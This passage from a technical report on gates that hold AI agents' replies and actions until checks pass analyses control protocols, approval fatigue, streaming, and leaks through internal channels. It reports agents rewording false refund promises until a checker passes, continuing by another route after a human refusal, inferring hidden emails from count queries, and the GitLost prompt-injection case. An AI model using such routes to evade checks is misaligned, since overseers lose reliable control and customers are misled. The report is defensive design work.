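The strictest finding is "hold", so the gate sends the draft, with all three faults listed, to an employee. She can't confirm the new address, and at 14:18 she redirects the reply to the address on the account. The gate runs the procedure again, and because the strictest finding is now "revise", it returns the draft to the agent. The application opens a case for the refund team, and at 14:21 the agent submits a new draft: "I can't approve this refund myself, so a colleague will review it." The new draft passes every check, and the gate releases it.

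The shop could instead let the agent correct the text first, so the employee never has to read the false promise. This would save time when the only problem is an address. But if the gate holds a reply because an attacker may have manipulated the agent, the agent shouldn't keep working on it.

### VeriWeave Govern

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built and tested a control with three outcomes: allow, review and deny. It checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, including messages to outsiders, so the shop's reply would reach it as a request to send. No language model takes part in the final decision:

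1. If any matching rule denies the action, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if a matching rule asks for review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches, the answer is review.
3. Otherwise, the answer is allow.

Evidence must be of the required type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change request. A statistical model scores each document on features such as its source, age and signature, and the system accepts only documents that score above a threshold.

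The system records the rules that matched, the reasons, its assessment of the evidence and a fingerprint of the policy version, and links the records in a chain. Staff can replay an old request under the policy in force at the time and get the same decision. Before activating a proposed policy, they can also run old cases through it to see which decisions would change. The refund shop could check this way how many of last month's replies a new address rule would have held.

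The main test used 60,000 synthetic cases. The system gave the right answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent to review. Ordinary role-based permissions wrongly allowed 50.5%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key follows the same rules about evidence and review that the system enforces, so this mostly shows that the software does what they designed it to do. Removing one control at a time is more informative:

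| Control removed | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence requirement | 28.73% |
| Precedence of denial | 21.15% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.84% |
| Human review | 8.90% |
| Use of the right policy version | 6.65% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.08% |

For a second test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, covering public administration, company IT and data governance. Two people labelled them without seeing any system's answers and agreed on every one. They labelled 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. Their full agreement suggests the scenarios were fairly clear-cut.

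Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system matched the human labels in 80.0% of the scenarios, as did two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar. In all 30 of its errors, the system sent an allowable case to a person for review, and these made up 37.5% of the allowable cases. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, matched the labels in 97.3% of the scenarios. It sent only one allowable case to review, but it also sent three prohibited cases, which a person might have approved.

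None of these four systems wrongly allowed anything. But only 70 of the scenarios called for a review or denial, so a system that wrongly allows 4% of such cases could still wrongly allow none of the 70.

The needless reviews probably come from the policy, not the software. The developers also initially marked for review 30 scenarios that both annotators allowed, and three engines with equivalent policies got the same score. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend more specific rules for low-risk cases, without weakening the rule that denial takes precedence.

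Gemma averaged 1.34 seconds per decision and OPA averaged 1.89 milliseconds. They ran on different setups, so the comparison is rough.

### Sending exactly what the gate checked

A verdict applies to one text, one recipient and one version of the rules, and any of them can change before the reply goes out. The application may add a footer, a colleague may fix a sentence, or the shop may adopt a new refund policy. The gate can tie its verdict to what it checked with a fingerprint:

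f = H(content, recipient, channel, policy version, run)

The gate signs the fingerprint f together with an expiry time and a single-use number. The service that sends the email computes f again from the message it is about to send and the current policy. It doesn't send the email if the fingerprints differ, the verdict has expired, or the number has already been used. The gate therefore has to check the finished email, after the application has filled in the template and added attachments.

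UT Austin's slides apply the same approach to human approvals, which expire after 15 minutes. If anything has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request instead of reusing the old approval.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the permission is still valid. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment before the owner revokes the only approval. The files and the target are unchanged, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in 5 it still applied after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

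Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose a manager approves a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then revokes the second approval. Separate checks would let the change through because the first approval is still live and the second is for version 8, even though no valid approval covers the change. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition at the moment the change takes effect.

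In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, coding agents fixed bugs and tried to publish the result to production after someone had revoked their permission to do so. A service that checked only the files and target accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agent published to a test environment instead, as its instructions allowed. The permission check added less than a millisecond.

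Rechecking can also be too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a routine audit note and a failed validation both change a record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the planned action unsafe. So the shop should recheck the facts behind the reply, such as the refund's status and the customer's address. If it compared the version number of the whole customer record, a corrected phone number would stop the email.

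### The output commit problem

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. When a computer in a distributed system crashes, the system can return to an earlier saved state and continue from there. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) divides the methods into those that rely only on saved states and those that also use logs. If the crashed computer has sent a message to another computer in the system, the system can roll that computer back too, but it can't undo what has already gone to a printer or a customer.

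Before a distributed system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure that it will never have to return to a state from before the message. This is the output commit problem, and solving it delays the message, usually briefly, until the system's records are safe. A release gate also delays messages that nobody can take back, but it holds each one until the records justify sending it, so a message may never be sent.

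*Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. It holds external effects until the whole transaction passes validation. Until then, it can still undo local changes. Once an external effect has been released, the system can only record it or compensate for it.

A hold also has to stop everything that depends on the decision. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent toolkits, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work, and an action running alongside it still went through. For example, if an agent submitted a reply for approval and texted the customer in the same step, the customer would get the text while the reply was on hold.

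When live models ran on these toolkits, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action this way. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap caused no harm. Khan also found that when a run resumes in LangGraph, one of the toolkits, it repeats actions from before the pause. A single-use number on each verdict would stop the customer from getting the same email twice.

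### Why streaming defeats a gate

An application that streams a reply word by word releases it before the gate can check the whole text. The words "Your refund of $240" could continue with "is on its way" or "needs a colleague's approval". A check made at the dollar amount may block an honest reply, and one made at the end comes after the customer has read any false promise. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for checking streamed text, identifies these as two errors that streaming adds to the usual ones. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise attributes both needless blocks and missed harm to checking text before the rest of it is available.

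Good test scores for streaming checks may not carry over to refund replies. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful response in typical test collections is harmful from its first word, so a check can score well by judging the question alone. But a false claim about a refund may become false only in its last few words.

The safest choice is to wait for the whole reply. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for its guardrails software, makes this the default and warns that with streaming a customer may briefly see prohibited content. For live chat, where the delay matters more, there are compromises:

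- **Checked chunks.** In the default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the software holds each part of the reply until it has checked it. It still can't compare a sentence with one the model hasn't written yet.
- **Checks in the background.** AWS also offers a mode that shows text at once and blocks only what follows a detected problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information.
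- **A buffer and pattern searches.** A gateway from Cisco holds the first 1,024 bytes by default, then searches the text for patterns each time it grows by at least 500 characters. It doesn't use a model judge for each chunk.
- **Fixed progress messages.** The application shows approved sentences such as "I'm checking your order" and holds the actual answer until the gate has read all of it.

The last option suits the refund shop best. The agent finishes its tool calls before it writes its final answer, so the gate can check the grant, evidence and address while the model is writing. The customer then waits only for the checks on the text.

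### How many replies a person has to read

Even a fairly accurate gate can create a lot of work. In an invented example, a company's agents produce 10,000 results a day, of which 2% are bad. The gate catches 80% of the bad results and wrongly holds 5% of the good ones.

| | Produced | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Good results | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

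Only 160 of the 650 holds (about a quarter) are correct, and 40 bad results still go out. At three minutes per hold, the reviews take 32.5 hours a day, which is full-time work for four people.

Most of this work comes from the good results. If the company cut its false-hold rate from 5% to 1%, it would hold 258 results a day, and 62% of those holds would be correct. Catching 90% of the bad results instead of 80% would add only 20 holds a day.

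Each additional check brings false holds of its own. If five independent checks each wrongly hold 2% of good results, the share of good results that at least one of them holds is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

or about 940 a day. Real checks aren't fully independent. If all five made their mistakes on the same results, the share would stay at 2%, and if their mistakes never overlapped, it would be 10%. A company therefore has to measure the combined rate, because five checks that each look accurate can still swamp its reviewers.

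Mohsenzadegan and colleagues treat review capacity as part of the control system, because overloaded staff may bypass the gate or approve mechanically. They recommend tracking needless reviews, waiting times and recurring reasons for review. If the same unknown action comes up for review every day, someone should write a rule for it.

### Approval fatigue

In the Anthropic study, testers rejected only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the company's checking model blocked 89% of them. If the reviewers in the invented example caught bad results at the testers' rate, they would stop 22 of the 160 they saw, and 178 of the day's 200 would reach customers. The reviewers would probably catch more than that, because a quarter of the results in their queue are bad, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

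Rejection rates also vary with the kind of decision. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap suggests that people don't simply approve everything, though it doesn't measure attention alone, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Reviewers also seem to approve more agent-written code, and comment on it less, as they gain experience reviewing it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient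 in general. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, though, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve the extra approvals.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who decided on every action with people who first wrote rules and then decided only on what their rules left open. The first group approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The rule-writers saw fewer requests but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Even counting the overreaching actions that their rules blocked automatically, 60.4% went ahead.

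A company can test its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals that contain a serious but harmless error, and blocking any that are approved before they take effect. The refund shop could plant a reply with the wrong amount once a day. If reviewers regularly missed the error, the shop would know that their approval was weak evidence that a reply was correct.

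### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

Poor approval requests make careless approval more likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give enough information, often because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the files.

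For the same reason, a request that says only "Approve reply to ticket 4471?" is of little use. AWS recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, with the main points highlighted. For the held refund reply, the employee might see:

```
reply:         "Your refund of $240 is on its way. ..."
recipient:     address on the ticket, not the one on the account
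held because:  nobody has confirmed this address
also wrong:    no refund exists; one line comes from the fraud note
if sent:       a stranger may learn about the customer's order
choices:       use the account address / confirm the new one / refuse
deadline:      15:00
```

The agent's reasoning should come after the records, if it appears at all, because an agent that mistakenly concludes it issued the refund will probably give a convincing explanation.

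A hold also needs a time limit, because a customer who gets no answer may assume the shop is ignoring her. Wang and colleagues propose a method for testing agents in which each hold records what would end it, its deadline and what happens when the deadline passes. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. According to UT Austin's slides, an operator's absence must never count as permission.

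For the refund reply, the safe default could be a fixed message sent to the account address: "We've received your request and haven't decided on it yet." The shop would have to approve this wording in advance, and the gate would check it like any other reply.

A late approval shouldn't release an old result. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's network connections until a separate service decides on them. When the deadline passes, the software closes the connection and cancels its identifier, so a later approval can't open it. In the refund case, the grant expires at 14:32. If the employee answered at 14:50, the Trust Authority would have to issue a new grant and the gate would have to rerun every check.

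### Agents that revise until they pass

An agent that can resubmit its draft as often as it likes will eventually find a gap in the gate. Suppose a model check catches a false statement 80% of the time, and each new wording gets an independent chance. The probability that at least one of n false drafts passes is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one draft, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a check that catches one wording will often catch a similar one. But the agent also learns from each rejection, which works in its favor. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because repeated rewording until something passes has the same effect.

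An exact check doesn't weaken in this way, because repeated attempts don't change whether the payment service has a refund on record. But the check only works on a statement that the gate has recognized as a claim about the refund, and the agent may reword "Your refund is on its way" as "Your refund is progressing well" and then as "Everything is taken care of". The last version is vague enough that a check may find no claim in it, while the customer still expects her money.

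Under the procedure above, a third failed draft therefore triggers a hold. Like denied requests, failed drafts are counted per ticket, not per run. The reviewer should also see the earlier drafts, because "Everything is taken care of" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know it replaced a false promise.

The gate's feedback also affects how the agent revises its reply. If the feedback is that the phrase "on its way" failed, the agent will probably change the phrase. Feedback that no refund exists and that the reply must say so gives the agent the information it needs to write a true reply.

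The agent also shouldn't influence the verdict on its own draft. In *Beyond Object Validation*, the program that produces a release may propose a decision, but a separate validator derives its own decision from the records and compares the two. The validator doesn't use the program's scoring rules or decision templates.

A person's refusal needs the strongest protection against repeated attempts. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. So when a manager rejects a refund reply, the gate should check every later draft for that ticket against her reason, however the agent rewords the reply.

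## Deployed gates and the exits they do not cover

An organization that wanted the gate described so far would have to build most of it. Several existing products hold an agent's output for inspection, but they check different parts of a run at different times.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows run a coding agent in response to events in a software repository, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to change things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has, so one of its security principles is to "stage and vet all writes".

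Suppose someone reports that the shop's checkout page crashes, and an agent writes a fix. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens next:

1. The agent works with read-only permissions. To open a pull request (a proposed code change) or post a comment, it files a request, which the software saves instead of carrying out.
2. After the agent has finished, a separate job passes the saved requests, the code change and the original instructions to a second AI agent. This one has no write permissions either and can only return a pass or a fail.
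3. After a pass, further jobs carry out the requests, each with only the write permission it needs.

The second agent looks for planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, finding any of these blocks every write, and so does a failure of the check itself. The check is on by default, but the workflow's author can turn it off. The agent can read the saved files but not the live repository, so it cannot confirm a comment such as "I ran the tests and they pass".

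Fixed rules cover the rest. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists limits on how many writes of each kind a run may make (usually one comment and one pull request), which repositories it may write to, and which websites the text may link to. A team can also require named reviewers to approve access to the write credentials.

One of these rules comes close to a check for false success. Each saved request has an identifier, and the agent can make a later request depend on an earlier one by including that identifier. If the agent writes the comment "The update is complete" and includes the update's identifier, the comment goes out only if the update succeeded, not if it was skipped or cancelled. But the agent decides whether to include the identifier, and without it the comment goes out even if the update failed. The refund shop could adopt this rule and require the condition for any reply that says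 a refund has been made.

An agent can also report that it couldn't complete its task. GitHub treats this as a failure and can open an issue about it, but the report can accompany ordinary outputs and doesn't hold them back.

After release, GitHub can check what became of each output. GitHub's *Outcomes* bases this check on the state of the repository, not on the agent's own assessment. A pull request counts as accepted once someone merges it. A comment counts as accepted if someone reacts or replies to it, even if the reply is an angry correction. These results can help a team adjust its gate, but they arrive only after the output is public.

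Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's blog post, describes an attack called GitLost that the security company Noma demonstrated in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post a public comment. Comments are a permitted kind of output, and a scan for passwords and keys isn't designed to stop an ordinary paragraph from a private document. To catch such a paragraph, the gate would have to compare who may read the source with who can read the comment.

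GitHub also works on controlling what goes into the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides material from the agent based on its author's standing in the repository and who has vetted it. Such a filter could keep a stranger's issue from reaching the agent.

### OpenAI's guardrails and Claude Code's hooks

OpenAI's Agents SDK, whose run loop is described in the first section, lets a developer attach a function called an output guardrail to an agent's final answer. The function receives the answer and can stop it by raising an error. OpenAI recommends using it to validate or redact the answer before it leaves the system. Developers write the function themselves, so it could search the tool executor's log for denied refunds or check only for swear words.

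An output guardrail runs only if its agent is the last one in the workflow, as OpenAI notes. If the support agent hands its draft to a translation agent that writes the final reply in French, the support agent's guardrail never runs. The shop has to attach a guardrail to the translation agent too.

OpenAI's tool guardrails, which check individual tool calls, cover developer-defined functions but not handovers between agents or the built-in tools for running commands, operating a computer and editing files. An agent with a command line might therefore send an email that no guardrail examines.

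The toolkit handles pending approvals more strictly. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, a run that needs approval for a tool call returns the pending decision and a saved state, and the final answer can stay empty. If the shop paused the $240 refund instead of denying it, there would be no reply to release until the manager decided. The customer would not get a premature promise, but would also hear nothing in the meantime. If the manager says no, the run resumes, and whether the reply is true again depends on whatever guardrail the developer wrote.

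OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library. According to its October 2025 documentation, when a guardrail crashes, the default is to continue as if the guardrail had found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder meant the opposite by fail-safe defaults. A developer who wants the run to stop has to switch on a strict mode.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a team can set a script, called a Stop hook, to run when the agent finishes its turn. The script can send the agent back to work with a reason, such as a failing test. This suits any required step that a program can check. But in an interactive session, the agent's message is already on the user's screen when the script runs, so the hook can't hold it back.

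### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's control acts before each tool call. A company writes rules in plain English, and a language model compares every call the agent proposes with those rules and the user's request. In one Google Cloud example, which closely resembles the refund case, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75. When a customer asks for an $89 refund, the policy engine rejects the call and returns a reason that the agent can pass on to the customer.

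The engine checks tool calls, so it doesn't check a reply that follows a denial and contains no tool call. Google uses a separate product to scan responses and mask personal and health data. As Google describes them, neither check would compare a reply such as "Your refund is on its way" with the engine's denial of that refund.

Google's semantic governance policies can check where a message is going when the agent sends it through a tool. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The policy allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor.

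The judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. The company therefore has to put facts such as the date of the earnings release into the agent's instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the verdict may be wrong. An approval has to appear in the conversation, where the judge receives both a manager's decision and a customer's claim about it only as text.

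The product is still a preview. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warned that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommended a trial run before enforcing them. The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses. Streaming already prevents a check on the reply, and here it also lets tool calls through unchecked.

### Credal's action release gates

Credal, which sells software for managing company agents, gives its product almost the same name that this report uses for the check. *Action Release Gates* is the vendor's own account and contains no measurements.

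In its example, an employee locked out of a laptop asks for help in a chat channel. Only the IT department may look up recovery keys. A front-desk agent passes the request to an IT agent, which fetches the key with an IT employee's credentials and drafts an answer. A person has to approve the answer before it goes back. The approver sees where the request came from and where the answer is going, which data the agent got through the extra permissions, every tool call with its inputs and outputs, and the full conversation. The approver can also edit the answer.

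Credal's software detects where data can cross from an agent with extra permissions to one without them, and it blocks use of the privileged agent until someone has configured the gate there. This guards against a common weakness of gates, which is that people forget to cover a channel. But an administrator can set the gate to "bypass", and Credal then holds that person responsible for whatever goes wrong.

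The gate opens a review only when the agent has used permissions that the requester lacks. In the refund case, it would open one if the agent read the fraud-risk note for a customer, but not if the agent made a false promise based only on the customer's own order. Credal claims that the gates eliminate the risks of planted instructions, agent mistakes and leaks through summaries. That is hard to believe of any check that relies on a person's attention, since the testers in Anthropic's study rejected so few dangerous commands.

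### What the products check

| | GitHub | OpenAI output guardrail | Claude Code Stop hook | Google | Credal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of the check | After the run, before any write | At the final answer | At the end of a turn | Before each tool call | When an answer leaves a privileged agent |
| Grant | Permitted kinds and numbers of writes | Developer's code | Team's script | User's request and company rules | Use of extra permissions |
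| Evidence | Success of an earlier write, if the agent names it | Developer's code | Team's script | Only what the conversation contains | A person can read the tool calls |
| Denials and exceptions | A failed check or named write blocks | A pending approval leaves no final answer | Team's script | Blocks the call, not later text | A person can read the tool calls |
| Classification | Scan for secrets | Developer's code | Team's script | Rules applied to tool calls | Marks data obtained with extra permissions |
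| Destination | Permitted repositories and link domains | Developer's code | Team's script | Recipient named in a tool call | Shown to the approver |

None of these products has a built-in release check for two of the five inputs. They don't automatically compare a list of required steps with records that the services wrote, or the finished text with the requests refused during the run. GitHub comes closest on evidence, with its named conditions and an experimental output that merges a pull request only after policy checks pass. Broda's rule for holding a correct-looking reply depends on these two inputs, so a team that wants to apply it has to write those checks itself, perhaps inside an OpenAI guardrail or a Stop hook.

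### Exits other than the reply

The support agent may send data elsewhere before it writes to the customer. It could include the fraud-risk note in a request to an outside address-checking service or a message to the refund team's agent, or save it to memory that a later run will read. The note may also end up in a log that contractors can open.

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends scanning every output path, including replies, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. The filter should mask most personal data and block credentials. AWS notes that its own memory service removes personal data from long-term records by default but keeps the original content in short-term memory. It also advises logging what the filter found and where the text was going, because a sudden rise in detections may indicate an attack.

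Using the same filter on every path can't account for who reads each one. If every name and address in a log is masked, an investigator can't easily tell who received a reply. AWS warns that people work around the filter when masking is too broad.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much sensitive data agents leak through internal paths. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task gave the agents a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, but required only about three of them. A coordinating agent and a worker did the task, and any field it didn't require counted as a leak wherever it appeared. In one example, a scheduling agent returned a faultless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

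Across 4,979 runs, sensitive data leaked into 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of exchanges between agents and 46.7% of shared memories. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked through an internal path but not into the final output. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an audit of final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

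A filter on the final output did not reduce internal leaks, which occur in places such as messages and memory. In a smaller test without attackers, it cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. When El Yagoubi and colleagues also redacted messages and memory, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

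The study tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its definition of a leak is strict, because it counts messages between two agents of the same company, which may never reach an outsider. The leak rate is also uncertain. In the main test, internal messages leaked in about 69% of runs without an attack, but in a separate test of four toolkits they leaked in only 28–35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own breakdown doesn't support this. The finding that internal messages leak more often than final outputs is firmer, since it held for all five models and in all four fields.

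Even a read-only tool is an exit, because whoever operates it receives what the agent sends it. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Links can also leak data. If the reply contains a web address ending in "risk=critical", the site's owner learns the risk level when the customer clicks, or earlier if her mail program loads a preview. GitHub replaces links to unlisted sites with the word "(redacted)" for this reason. It also keeps raw logs out of the failure reports it posts, because the logs may contain secrets.

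GitHub's design shows that closing exits is easier than filtering them. The agent can't write to the repository, and its network traffic goes through a proxy that allows only listed sites. The shop could similarly give its support agent no email tool, no general web access and no memory that lasts beyond the ticket.

### Is the gate redundant?

A company that checks every tool call this carefully might question whether it still needs a release gate, since an agent that can't take forbidden actions or see secrets should give harmless replies.

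The strongest version of this idea is Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, which engineers at the software company Redpanda presented in August 2026 in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. It places a service between the agent and its tools. The service can deny an agent's call, hold it for a decision or narrow it, for example from all orders to one customer's. It also removes records and fields and masks text in the tool's response before the model sees it. In the refund case, it would remove the fraud-risk note.

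Two parties set the rules. The owner of the data, here the fraud team, sets the maximum, and whoever builds the agent can only restrict it further. If T stands for the set of exchanges that a policy allows, S for the owner's policy and A for the agent's, then

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

The engineers prove this under stated conditions, including that every call passes through the service. When those conditions hold, a careless developer can't give an agent more than the fraud team has allowed.

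They tested a prototype with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 71 tasks in imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In both columns below, the agent's prompt contained six rules for handling data.

| | Prompt rules only | With the service |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change carried out | 5.5% | 0.0% |
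| Any of these | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task fulfilled safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The engineers chose tasks where the rules should apply, so the drop in fulfilled tasks doesn't show how much ordinary work the service would block. When they gave equal weight to each family of similar tasks, the service reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, less than in the raw figures.

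The experiment also tested an alternative to the service, a second model that read each of the agent's messages and could replace it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of those trials failed, compared with none under the service. This is better evidence against relying on text review alone than against checks at the end of a run. Most of the failures in the experiment were cases of protected data reaching the model, which reviewing finished text cannot prevent. The reviewer also saw only the text, whereas a release gate compares it with the record.

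### What only a finished run reveals

With this service around every tool, the agent in the refund run could still make a false promise in its final message. The service would rightly deny the $240 refund, but the paper acknowledges that it "cannot police the agent's final prose". The service also gives the agent no reason for a denial, so the agent could invent one.

A check on tool calls also can't detect a missing call. If the agent tells a customer that her order doesn't qualify for a refund without consulting the refund policy, no tool call breaks a rule. The omission shows only when someone compares the finished run with the list of required steps.

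An agent can also work out hidden information by combining answers it is allowed to get. In one trial, the service hid customers' email addresses but still let the agent search by them. The agent asked how many addresses contained "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and the counts (two, one and one) revealed part of the hidden data. Four other answers, from 1,065 trials with the service, included an exact address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual format. A gate that compared the answer with the protected records could catch the reconstructed addresses. The counts would be harder to catch, because no single number is secret.

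Filtering can mislead an agent, which may assume that the records it receives are complete. Suppose the service returns two of the customer's three orders and the agent writes, "You have no other orders with us." The service logs the removal, so a gate with access to that log could hold the sentence. The agent couldn't have known about the removal, and telling it would reveal that a hidden order exists.

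A tool-boundary service could handle most of these cases if the shop also made sending the reply a tool call and the service checked the whole run before allowing it. The paper's design allows rules based on earlier events, though the released prototype doesn't run them. One service could then check both the earlier tool calls and the reply, but its check on the reply would need the grant, the evidence, the denials, the labels and the address, which would make it a release gate at the tool boundary.

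The objection does hold for actions. A gate that reads the final reply can't recall a payment or restore a deleted record, so the tool executor should enforce the refund limit. The objection also holds for secrets the agent doesn't need, since withholding the fraud note is safer than searching every reply for traces of it. And it holds when a run produces no free text. If the agent can only choose between approved letters, and the payment service fills in the amount and selects the letter that matches the refund's status, a separate gate has little left to find. A shop that can build only one of the two controls at first should start with the tool boundary and approved letters, then add the gate when it lets the agent write its own replies.
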